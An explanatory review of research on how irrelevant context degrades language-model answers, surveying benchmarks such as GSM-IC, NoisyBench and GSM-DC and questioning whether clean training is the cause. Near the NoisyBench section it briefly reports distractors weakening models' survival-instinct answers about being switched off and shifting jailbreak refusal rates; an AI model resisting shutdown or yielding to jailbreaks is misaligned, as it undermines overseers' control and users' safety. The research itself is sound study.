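# How training on clean inputs leaves models prone to act on irrelevant context

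## What is clean training, and what counts as irrelevant context?

A language model is a program that reads text and writes what is likely to come next. With enough training, it can answer questions, write working code and issue commands to other software. The text it reads often includes material irrelevant to the task, and that material can change the result. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a school maths problem. Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts her two months, and the model had to work out how much she would spend on a year's supply. It correctly answered $48. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, it answered $96.

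The neighbour's shampoo is irrelevant to the calculation. The model didn't use the number ten, but it still made a mistake. It multiplied $8 by twelve months and ignored the fact that a bar lasts two months. When the researchers prompted the model to split the problem into smaller questions first, it did use the ten and answered $960.

### What a model reads

A model's context is everything it has to read before it answers or acts, including instructions, documents, chat history and the outputs of other programs. In a test, the context is often just a question. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues point out in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) that this is rarely true in use, where the question comes with search results, snippets of old conversation and leftovers from earlier steps of a task.

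Some of a model's context comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context for the model to use. Because the system picks passages by resemblance, the irrelevant ones it retrieves also tend to look relevant.

Another part comes from tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that a model writes to make other software do something, such as look up an order or run a calculation. The software's output then goes into the context. An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their outputs before it acts again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) credits this pattern to ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and uses each output to make the next decision. An irrelevant passage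 that enters the context at one step stays there for later steps unless something trims the context.

### Where the tidiness comes from

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, which *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as books, web content and code. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and receives a reward when it succeeds.

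Clean training means training on curated examples in which everything in the context is needed, or at least relevant. The term fits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning much better than pretraining, because developers filter web text mostly for quality, and ordinary web pages still contain digressions, menus and adverts. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, curation takes a different form for each kind of data.

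Shi and colleagues compare the usual word-problem tests to school exams, where each problem contains only what the pupil needs. They start from GSM8K, a collection of problems in which every number is used in the calculation. It has a training portion as well as a test portion, so a model can practise on the same kind of problem it is later tested on.

Reading-comprehension datasets usually pair each question with a passage that contains the answer, but some passages are cleaner than others. DROP, a reading test that Shi and colleagues also used, has long passages, and answering a question about the shortest touchdown run in a football game requires reading past the field goals. Later researchers therefore overstate the case when they write that existing benchmarks rely solely on clean inputs. Still, DROP gives each question the passage it is about.

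Training data for tool use can also be clean. *APIGen* (2024) describes an automated pipeline that generates requests together with the correct tool calls. Its designers had to extend the pipeline to produce examples in which no call was possible, which they wanted because a standard benchmark tests irrelevance detection, the ability to call no tool when none of those offered fits the request. They made 8,000 more examples by taking finished ones and deleting either a tool that the answer called or some details that the call required. Failures of irrelevance detection can look reasonable at a glance. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model that received the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called a tool named lawsuit_search.

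Finally, agents practise in simulated environments, such as a mock shop or airline desk where another model plays the customer. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says that current methods rely on carefully curated instructions and stable environments. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same criticism in nearly the same words, but it is hardly independent evidence, since LongCat is a model from the Chinese company Meituan, where several of Chen's co-authors work. Two other papers offer better corroboration. *Verified Tool Calls* notes that two well-known agent benchmarks, ToolBench and AgentBench, assume that a tool's response reflects what really happened, and *PALADIN* (2025) says that existing training ignores timeouts and malformed outputs. All of these works propose remedies of their own, so their descriptions are informed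 but come from interested parties, and none is an audit of what the large laboratories train on.

### Kinds of context

Researchers like to study context with a sentence that the model must finish, such as "The capital of Germany is". They put something in front of it and watch what happens to "Berlin". *The Intrusion Pathway* sorts what can go in front into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Relation to the question |
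|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | States a false answer |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Same sort of fact, different country |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A sensible statement on an unrelated subject |
| Random | "Calculator." | A word that states nothing |

These differ in effect as well as in content, and the sentence about France actually strengthens the model's support for "Berlin".

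In work on retrieval, "irrelevant" often means only that a text lacks the information needed for the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Llama See, Llama Do* that this definition is too broad. If the question is which continent Greece is on, it covers "Messi is a football player", the true statement that Japan is in Asia, the false statement that Greece is in Asia, and Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colourless green ideas. It also covers text that helps the model answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, tended to finish "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" or "football". When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, the model's top choices shifted to Spanish.

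A distractor is therefore a narrower category, limited to material in the context that does not help with the task and should not change the answer. A random distractor comes from an unrelated source and has no link to the question, as in the last two rows of the table. A hard negative is a distractor that looks relevant because it closely resembles the question. For the Berlin question, a passage about Bonn's years as capital of West Germany would be a hard negative.

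Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built NoisyBench, a benchmark that poses 2,766 problems in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random stretch of somebody's unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative that a language model wrote to match the problem. The team filtered out cases in which the added text helped. "Random" here means a whole document or conversation, but in the work on the capital of Germany it means a single word, so the two lines of work's results on "random context" are not directly comparable.

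A hard negative can resemble the correct information so closely that it becomes a contradiction rather than a distractor. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could find a numeric code stated somewhere in its context. Other codes under a different label, such as "backup code", did no harm. But decoy sentences that matched the right one word for word except for the number cut accuracy from 100% to 67% with one decoy, 33% with two, and zero with fifty, with 15 trials for each figure. If the sentences differ only in the number, they contradict each other and nothing in them shows which number is right. Guessing blindly among three would also give 33% accuracy.

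Adding text to a maths problem can also change the question, in which case a different answer is not evidence of distraction. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for additions that make models fail. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 7/128 to a problem about coin flips, but answered 7/32 when the problem ended with "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." But when the team read through the altered problems that had also defeated a stronger model, they found that 40% no longer meant the same as the originals.

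### False is not the same as irrelevant

Suppose a document in the context states that the capital of Germany is Munich. This conflicts with what the model learned in training, and it is debatable what the model should do. The document may be wrong, but people supply documents because a model's knowledge is incomplete or out of date, and a model that rejected every surprising document would be no use to them. An irrelevant sentence such as "Computers are useful" creates no such conflict, and the model should answer as if it were not there.

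The two problems can also move in opposite directions as models grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a word's raw score, the number that a model converts into a probability, rises when the word appears in the context. They compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The false statement therefore still had a slightly larger effect in the largest model. The Pythia family showed the same pattern. Both families date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about a 2026 model. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that a model that scores well on resisting falsehoods also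 ignores irrelevant context.

Neither problem requires an attacker, unlike prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model act against its user's wishes.

Research on agents blurs the categories further, because "noise" there covers more than distractors. Chen and colleagues add noise to tool outputs in the form of error messages, truncated results, wrong information and unnecessary detail. Only the unnecessary detail is a distractor. The rest are faults, and an agent would fail if it ignored them instead of noticing that the tool broke and trying something else.

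### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is a model's score when no distractors are present. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the same tasks with distractors added. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 60 of the same 100 when each comes with an unrelated paragraph, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robustness gap is 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues calculate the gap for agents the same way, counting completed tasks instead of correct answers.

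Other researchers report the share of the clean score that survives, which *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) calls relative robustness. In the example it is 60/80, or 75%, which could also be reported as a 25% drop. The choice of measure affects how large the loss looks. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not. Average accuracy was 58.7% on the clean versions and about 46.4% on those with the passage. That is a gap of 12.3 points, or a loss of 21% of the clean score. Akimitsu describes the loss as "about a quarter" because the paper divides the gap by the average over both versions.

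The gap can also understate the effect of irrelevant context, because a model that already fails a question cannot do worse on it. When Akimitsu excluded every pairing of model and problem with no correct answer in ten clean attempts, the estimated loss rose from 12.6 points (on the responses used for that check) to 17.1. A small gap may therefore mean that a model is robust or only that it is weak, so the gap is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

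The choice of questions can make irrelevant context look more harmful than it is. Shi and colleagues built their test from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy on these problems was 95.0% clean and 72.4% with an irrelevant sentence added, but accuracy with the same prompt was only about 60% on ordinary problems from the same source. A set chosen this way will include some problems solved by luck, and almost any rewording might undo those successes, so part of the 22.6-point gap probably has little to do with irrelevance.

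### Three claims

The literature on this subject makes three claims, often in one breath:

1. Models are distracted: irrelevant material in the context makes their answers or actions worse.
2. Clean training makes them so.
3. Noise training cures it. Noise training means training on examples or environments to which someone has added distractors or faults on purpose.

Chen and colleagues make all three claims in a single abstract: agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks, this "arises from a fundamental mismatch" between idealised training and messy reality, and training with noise makes them more robust. The explanation is plausible, but each claim needs its own evidence. Running the same tasks with and without distractors is enough to show that models are distracted. Showing that clean training is the cause requires comparing models that differ in the cleanliness of their training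 data and in as little else as possible. A fair test of training with noise would compare the noise-trained model with one given the same amount of extra clean training, test both on distractors unlike those used in training, and check that accuracy on clean inputs has not suffered.

A recent result shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, found that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40% relative to no documents. After training on question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. This is good evidence of distraction and encouraging evidence for noise training, although the training did not eliminate the problem. It does not establish that clean training caused the distraction, because noise training could reduce distraction whatever its cause.

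The remedy depends on the cause. If training on clean data makes models distractible, developers should change the data. If distraction comes from how these models process any text, developers may do better to keep irrelevant text out of the context.

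## How much does irrelevant context hurt models that do well on clean tests?

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added deliberately misleading sentences to the passages in reading tests. Shi and colleagues credit them with showing that this caused the question-answering systems of the time to make mistakes. In 2023 Shi and colleagues tested whether a large language model would also make mistakes when given a much milder distraction, a single irrelevant sentence built from a simple template. They called their test GSM-IC, short for grade-school maths with irrelevant context.

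### One extra sentence in a school maths problem

In one GSM-IC problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that take 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. Just before the question, the researchers inserted a sentence about either a person's daily ride to the bus station, which is close to the topic, or a person's shoe size, which is far from it. The person could be Jeanne's father or a stranger called Ada. The number could be similar in size to those in the problem or far out of range, such as a shoe size of 5,000. Combining these options turned 100 problems into 58,052, and the researchers checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the answers. To save money, they tested models on a random sample of 4,000.

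Adding an irrelevant sentence to the problem lowered the model's accuracy by 15 to 29 points under all four ways of prompting it. Accuracy fell most, from 83.0% to 54.4%, when the prompt asked for Python code instead of worked steps. It fell less, from 94.0% to 77.5%, when the prompt split the problem into smaller questions. Of the sentence's features, its topic mattered most. With step-by-step prompting, the model scored 80.7% when the sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy was also about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a relative of someone in the problem instead of a stranger, and about 4 points lower when it used a plausible number instead of an absurd one.

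Shi and colleagues also reported a stricter score, which counts a problem only if the model solves every version of it. By that standard, step-by-step prompting solved 6 of the 100 problems and the best method solved 18. The ordinary averages are the better guide, because each problem had about forty versions in the sample, and few models of that era would have solved all forty even if the changes had been harmless rewordings.

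Those results come from OpenAI models of 2022, and newer models do much better on the same test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest kind of GSM-IC problem, where the irrelevant sentence is on topic and has an overlapping character and a plausible number. Accuracy stayed high, without the collapse seen in the older models, and barely changed however long the models reasoned. The researchers were studying the length of reasoning, so they did not calculate a robustness gap.

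Progress in between was uneven. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) describes GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark on which adding one clause that seemed relevant but played no part in the solution cut leading models' scores by up to 65%. School maths with one stray sentence now looks easy for the best models, but harder tasks with far more irrelevant text do not.

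### NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench from eleven existing datasets. It contains 2,766 problems, each in four versions. Three of the datasets require the model to answer from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, and three are multiple-choice tests of alignment, covering social bias and the model's statements about itself. In the last two, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline.

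Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 9,000 English words, although those for the competition maths problems are much shorter. The retrieval datasets came with hard negatives, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning and alignment tests.

The team tested seven models, all of which reason at length before answering. The table gives NoisyBench's own averages for three of them, with ordinary means of the same eleven scores in brackets.

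| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 (80.2) | 70.8 (74.2) | 62.5 (67.3) | 48.0 (57.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 (75.4) | 61.1 (65.6) | 54.9 (61.0) | 50.2 (59.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 (48.5) | 11.6 (36.2) | 23.0 (37.2) | 6.3 (26.8) |

Hard negatives lowered the average NoisyBench score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's leading model when it came out in 2025, by about 30 points, or roughly a third. That average is misleading because the loss varied widely across tasks. The model's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 in the mock shop. It fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths, and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA, another retrieval test.

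For datasets that normally report accuracy, Lee and colleagues instead used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k set to 8 unless the dataset had its own value. This can greatly understate the damage from distractors. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent tries 98% of the time. If a distractor halves its success rate to 20%, pass@8 only drops to 83%. The customer-service tests use the opposite measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which magnifies any unreliability.

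All seven models date from 2025. NoisyBench and the related experiments by Gema, Chatziveroglou and their colleagues include no models from late 2026, so these numbers do not show how much of the weakness remains in current systems.

### Where the 80% comes from

The NoisyBench abstract reports a "catastrophic performance drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models", and the abstract that Lee and colleagues submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR repeats the figure. The 80% figure comes from the last row of the table, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a loss of 80.6%.

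NoisyBench's average is a harmonic mean. To calculate it, one divides 1 by each score, adds up the results and divides the number of scores by the total. A low score produces a large reciprocal, so one very bad result can swamp ten decent ones. Here is the whole sum for this model:

| Test | Clean | Hard negative | 1 ÷ clean | 1 ÷ hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 36.0 | 21.1 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
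| MultihopRAG | 73.0 | 26.0 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Musique | 60.0 | 8.1 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| BBEH-Mini | 17.2 | 9.6 | 0.058 | 0.104 |
| AIME25 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.0 | 27.4 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Self-awareness | 80.3 | 51.0 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Survival instinct | 76.5 | 41.0 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 73.0 | 61.0 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| TauBench, shop | 10.2 | 0.8 | 0.098 | 1.250 |
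| TauBench, airline | 36.0 | 22.0 | 0.028 | 0.045 |
| Total | 533.2 | 294.7 | 0.339 | 1.74 |

Dividing 11 by 0.339 gives 32.4, and dividing 11 by 1.74 gives 6.3. The mock shop contributes 1.25 of the 1.74. If the model had kept its clean score of 10.2 there and its other losses had stayed the same, its average with hard negatives would have been 18.6 instead of 6.3. The ordinary mean falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

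The choice of average also distorts the comparison between kinds of distractor. By NoisyBench's average, random documents hurt this model far more than random chat did, with scores of 11.6 and 23.0, but by the ordinary mean the two are almost level. Most of the gap in NoisyBench's average again comes from the shop, where the model scored 1.7 with random documents and 6.1 with random chat.

Someone choosing an agent may well prefer a harmonic mean, because it penalises a model that does very badly at one part of the job. But this model already did very badly in the shop on clean inputs, so the sharp drop in its score there is weak evidence about distraction.

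Calculated with ordinary means, the losses from hard negatives range from 21% for gpt-oss-120b to 45% for the small DeepSeek model, rather than from 30% to 81%. Gemini-2.5-Pro loses 29%. These are still large losses for text that should make no difference. The ordinary means also weaken the team's claim that strong clean performance is no protection, since the three models with the lowest clean scores lose the most. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern within the Qwen3 family, where larger models were generally more robust, although the gains had nearly stopped by 14 billion parameters.

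On BBQ, a test of social bias, Lee and colleagues found much larger drops with hard negatives, which are written to echo the theme of the question, than with random text. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat 84.0 and 85.0. Yet the paper cites the hard-negative scores as evidence for another headline claim, that random distractors alone can misalign a model, meaning that it stops behaving as its developers intended.

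Other rows partly support the claim. In the survival-instinct test, a model answers questions such as whether it minds being switched off. Random chat lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. But the effect did not appear in every model. DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 100 on the same test with and without random documents.

### Similarity and length

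A long hard negative could hurt performance because it resembles the question or because it is long. The cleanest evidence that resemblance matters comes from experiments that add a single passage and vary only its content.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, first worked out how tempting each irrelevant passage was. They gave a model a question and the passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

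distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A distractor passage counted as hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. Across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding one weak distractor to the passage that held the right answer lowered accuracy by between half a point and about 5 points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 6 to 11. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 81.1% with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor and 75.2% with a hard one.

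One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the right passage makes this clear. A hard distractor said that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. It answered correctly when given a weak distractor about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

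This finding is somewhat circular, because Amiraz and colleagues defined hard passages as those that had already misled the model. But the same passages tended to mislead different models, so the effect does not appear to be specific to each model. Some of the hard passages also mention a wrong answer, which makes them similar to false statements, a separate problem.

The same experiments suggest that better search won't solve this, because the irrelevant passages that a good search system ranks highly are also more likely to mislead the model. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down, and adding a second model to re-rank the results made the irrelevant ones at the top even more distracting.

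NoisyBench supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as distractors more closely resembled the question. But they pooled all three kinds of distractor, so the most similar group probably consists largely of hard negatives, which also differ from random chat in other ways. A further experiment is more convincing. The team mixed kinds of distractor while holding the total length fixed, and mixtures that included hard negatives lowered accuracy more than mixtures without them.

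Long irrelevant context can still hurt accuracy. Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled up to 90% of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, with Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles. On tests of 56 school maths problems, GPT-4o got 35 fewer right with this filler than on clean problems. The reasoning model o1-preview got 2 fewer, a difference too small to mean much because each test used a fresh sample of problems. Adding a couple of unnecessary details to the problem itself did not lower GPT-4o's score.

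That design probably exaggerates the effect of length. The team put the question first, then an enormous amount of filler introduced as "some context you may find useful", so a model that tried to use the filler was following the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that models did worse when random chat came after the question than before it, and they recommend putting the question last.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) provides a better test of length on its own. It put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad-style maths problems, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B. When the passages were instead mathematical lemmas with their proofs, which are much closer to the subject, the scores were almost the same, at 63.5% and 68.0%. In this case, a large amount of text lowered accuracy whether or not it was about maths. However, the lemmas were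 not written to match each problem, so they are less likely to mislead a model than a NoisyBench hard negative.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps models ignore irrelevant text, and on whether such text makes them reason for longer. In NoisyBench, the more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. In *Reasoning Shift*, adding the Shakespeare text cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from about 24,000 tokens to 12,000, and accuracy also fell. Perhaps models spend longer on text that seems written for the problem and stop early when there is simply a lot of text, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

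Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length directly, using very easy counting questions whose answer is always 2. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. One to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, appear in between.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they gave the model a reasoning budget along with instructions such as "think harder". In the other, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

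With mathematical distractors and little or no reasoning, the models given a reasoning budget were almost always right about the fruit. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and with Python snippets it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed mostly stable with mathematical distractors. With Python snippets, it started lower and improved with a larger budget. DeepSeek-R1 fell the most: with five mathematical distractors, its shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%.

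That last result is weaker than it looks. A model that chooses how long to reason may go on for longer because it is already confused, so the confusion could cause both the length and the mistake. DeepSeek-R1 did not show the same fall when the team set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4 got worse whether or not the team set the budget, which is much better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused the harm. Gema and colleagues read the reasoning and found models trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. Some considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

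Lee and colleagues report that once hard negatives were present, longer reasoning hurt performance for every model and dataset they examined. On clean inputs, by contrast, longer reasoning went with better scores on two of the datasets. But they only ranked answers that the models had produced freely, so the experiment does not prove that shorter reasoning would have prevented the errors. Confusion may have caused both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers. Their recommendation to clean up the context rather than rely on more reasoning may still be right.

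Extra reasoning seems to give some models more chances to use a distractor that looks like part of the problem. This doesn't always happen, since reasoning length made little difference on GSM-IC and o3 sometimes did better with more reasoning.

### When random text does no harm, or seems to help

Text on an obviously different subject often has little effect. When Gema and colleagues replaced the probabilities and Python code with musings on whether people perceive the essence of an apple differently, or with claims about cognitive biases, accuracy fell by at most about 2 points.

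A much stronger claim is that random text improves answers. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave models real Google search questions, the Wikipedia passage that held the answer, and varying numbers of random Wikipedia passages. They expected the random passages to hurt, but with the right passage placed next to the question, adding four random ones raised the accuracy of the model MPT from 21.5% to 29.3%. When a search system chose the passages, adding random ones improved Llama 2's accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts and strings of random words also improved accuracy.

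Even in the original results, the pattern had exceptions. One random passage lowered Llama 2's score from 56.4% to 48.6%, and it took fourteen to raise it to 58.6%. When the right passage was at the far end of the context, fourteen random ones lowered the score to 35.3%. Falcon did worse with random passages even in the favourable arrangement. Irrelevant passages that the search system had ranked highly were also harmful, and a single one lowered Llama 2's score to 42.8%.

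*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results and found a probable cause. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software also cut off every response at 15 tokens. As a result, many wrong answers were either truncated or refusals even though a document contained the answer. These failures were most common when there were few documents, so adding random ones seemed to help.

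Llama 3 scored 14.6% when given only the right passage and 68.7% when twelve random passages were added. This increase is not good evidence that noise helps, because with only the right passage, instead of answering, the model produced placeholders 73.6% of the time, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)".

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format that the models were trained for, dropped the five-token rule and the refusal option, and allowed 100 tokens. All five models they tested this way scored between 81% and 88% with the right passage alone. Adding fourteen random passages lowered every score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, the random passages still raised Qwen2.5's score by 2.2 points but lowered the other four models' scores, so they may still help slightly in some cases.

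The rebuttal includes no tests of the improved prompts on MPT, the model with the largest gain when the right passage was supplied, or on passages chosen by a search system, where Llama 2 had gained 35%. Still, the original prompt is such an obvious explanation for the gains that there is little reason to add random documents to a working system in the hope of better answers.

Random text can also help by hiding a misleading cue. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the task is to state how many rooms there are. Models treated it as the birthday paradox and attempted a complicated solution. Adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

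Lee and colleagues found a similar oddity with jailbreaks, prompts rewritten to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Adding random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate on these prompts from 38.1% to 49.0%, and adding random chat raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 42.0% to 57.5%. The models did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The team suggests that distractors make the signs of a jailbreak easier to detect, but the extra text may just as well have weakened the effect of the prompts' careful wording. In gpt-oss-120b, random documents instead lowered the refusal rate from 82.3% to 75.9%.

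## Is clean training the cause?

Clean training may be the cause because it doesn't reward checking whether information is relevant. Suppose a model learns arithmetic from GSM8K, where each solution uses every number in the problem. Using every number without checking its relevance never causes a mistake on these problems, so the data give the model no reason to learn to check. It may instead learn to assume that everything in its context is relevant and should be used. The same reasoning applies outside maths, for instance to tool-use data in which every request leads to a tool call.

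Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much such a presumption could matter. With beliefs expressed as odds, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × strength of the evidence

Suppose the wording of the sentence about the neighbour's shampoo in Maria's soap problem is 20 times as likely in an irrelevant sentence as in a relevant one. If 999 of every 1,000 training sentences were relevant, the odds of relevance start at 999 to 1. Dividing by 20 leaves them at about 50 to 1, a 98% probability that the shampoo matters. If only half were relevant, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%.

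These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and a language model need not do any such calculation. But they show how a model could be good at recognising irrelevant text and still use it. Starting from 0.999, lowering the belief to 50% would take evidence of about 1,000 to 1. The numbers also suggest that a few distractors in training might help a lot, since with just 5% irrelevant sentences, the same 20-to-1 evidence would lower the belief to about 49%.

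If clean training is the cause, adding distractors to the training problems should make a model much harder to mislead. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025).

### Problems built from graphs

The GSM-DC benchmark (grade-school maths with distracting context) generates each problem from a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks out the chain of nodes that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes off that chain. Arrows may run from the chain to a distractor but never back, so no distractor can affect the answer. The program then uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the relevant ones with the rest.

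In one two-step problem without distractors, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The task is to find the number of Zion Markets, which is 4. The hard version, so called because it has more distractors, places the same two facts among fourteen others about seafood and meat markets on four campuses. All the distractors, even the light ones, use the same vocabulary as the real problem, so they look relevant.

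The main score, step accuracy, counts a solution only if every equation is correct and the model calculates nothing that the answer doesn't require. A model that calculates one unnecessary quantity scores zero even if its final answer is right. All arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 5 counts, so 3 + 2 equals 0. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini ignored everything irrelevant but still failed because it evaluated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4.

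Yang and colleagues first tested six existing models, giving each five worked examples and a description of how the quantities were related. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from one to fifteen cut the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so part of the damage was wasted work rather than wrong answers.

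They describe the error rate as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors, m:

error rate ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step ones. At these values, doubling the number of distractors raises the error rate by 8% on two-step problems and 40% on five-step ones, which suggests that longer chains of reasoning are much more vulnerable.

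The larger exponent, 0.49, doesn't fit the scores, however. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, the error rate would have passed 100% by the fourth distractor. More distractors do lead to more errors, but the power law is at best a loose description of the increase.

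### The training experiment

Yang and colleagues note that they had no access to the models' training data, so these tests provide no evidence about the cause. They therefore trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters, on 30,000 problems each. They trained one copy on only clean problems and the others on problems with light, medium, hard or mixed amounts of distraction. All the training problems needed between 2 and 15 steps, and the tests also included longer ones of 16 to 22 steps.

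| Training problems | 2–15 steps, clean | 2–15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.95 | 35.91 | 17.05 | 13.19 |
| Light | 67.33 | 64.79 | 7.09 | 6.90 |
| Medium | 69.39 | 65.79 | 9.95 | 7.23 |
| Hard | 82.30 | 77.95 | 19.86 | 18.57 |
| Mixed | 78.09 | 73.23 | 15.62 | 15.33 |

On problems of familiar length, the clean-trained model had a robustness gap of 46 points. The model trained on hard distractors had a gap of about 4 points and did just as well on clean problems. Both started from the same weights and were trained on the same number of problems, so the difference in training data is by far the most likely explanation. This is the best evidence that clean training can make a model more distractible than it would otherwise be.

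Most of the clean-trained model's failures came from selecting the wrong steps. On problems with distractors, it followed the right path, with no missing or extra steps, only 41.3% of the time, and in most of those cases its arithmetic was also right. This is what we would expect if the model presumed that the information it was given was relevant.

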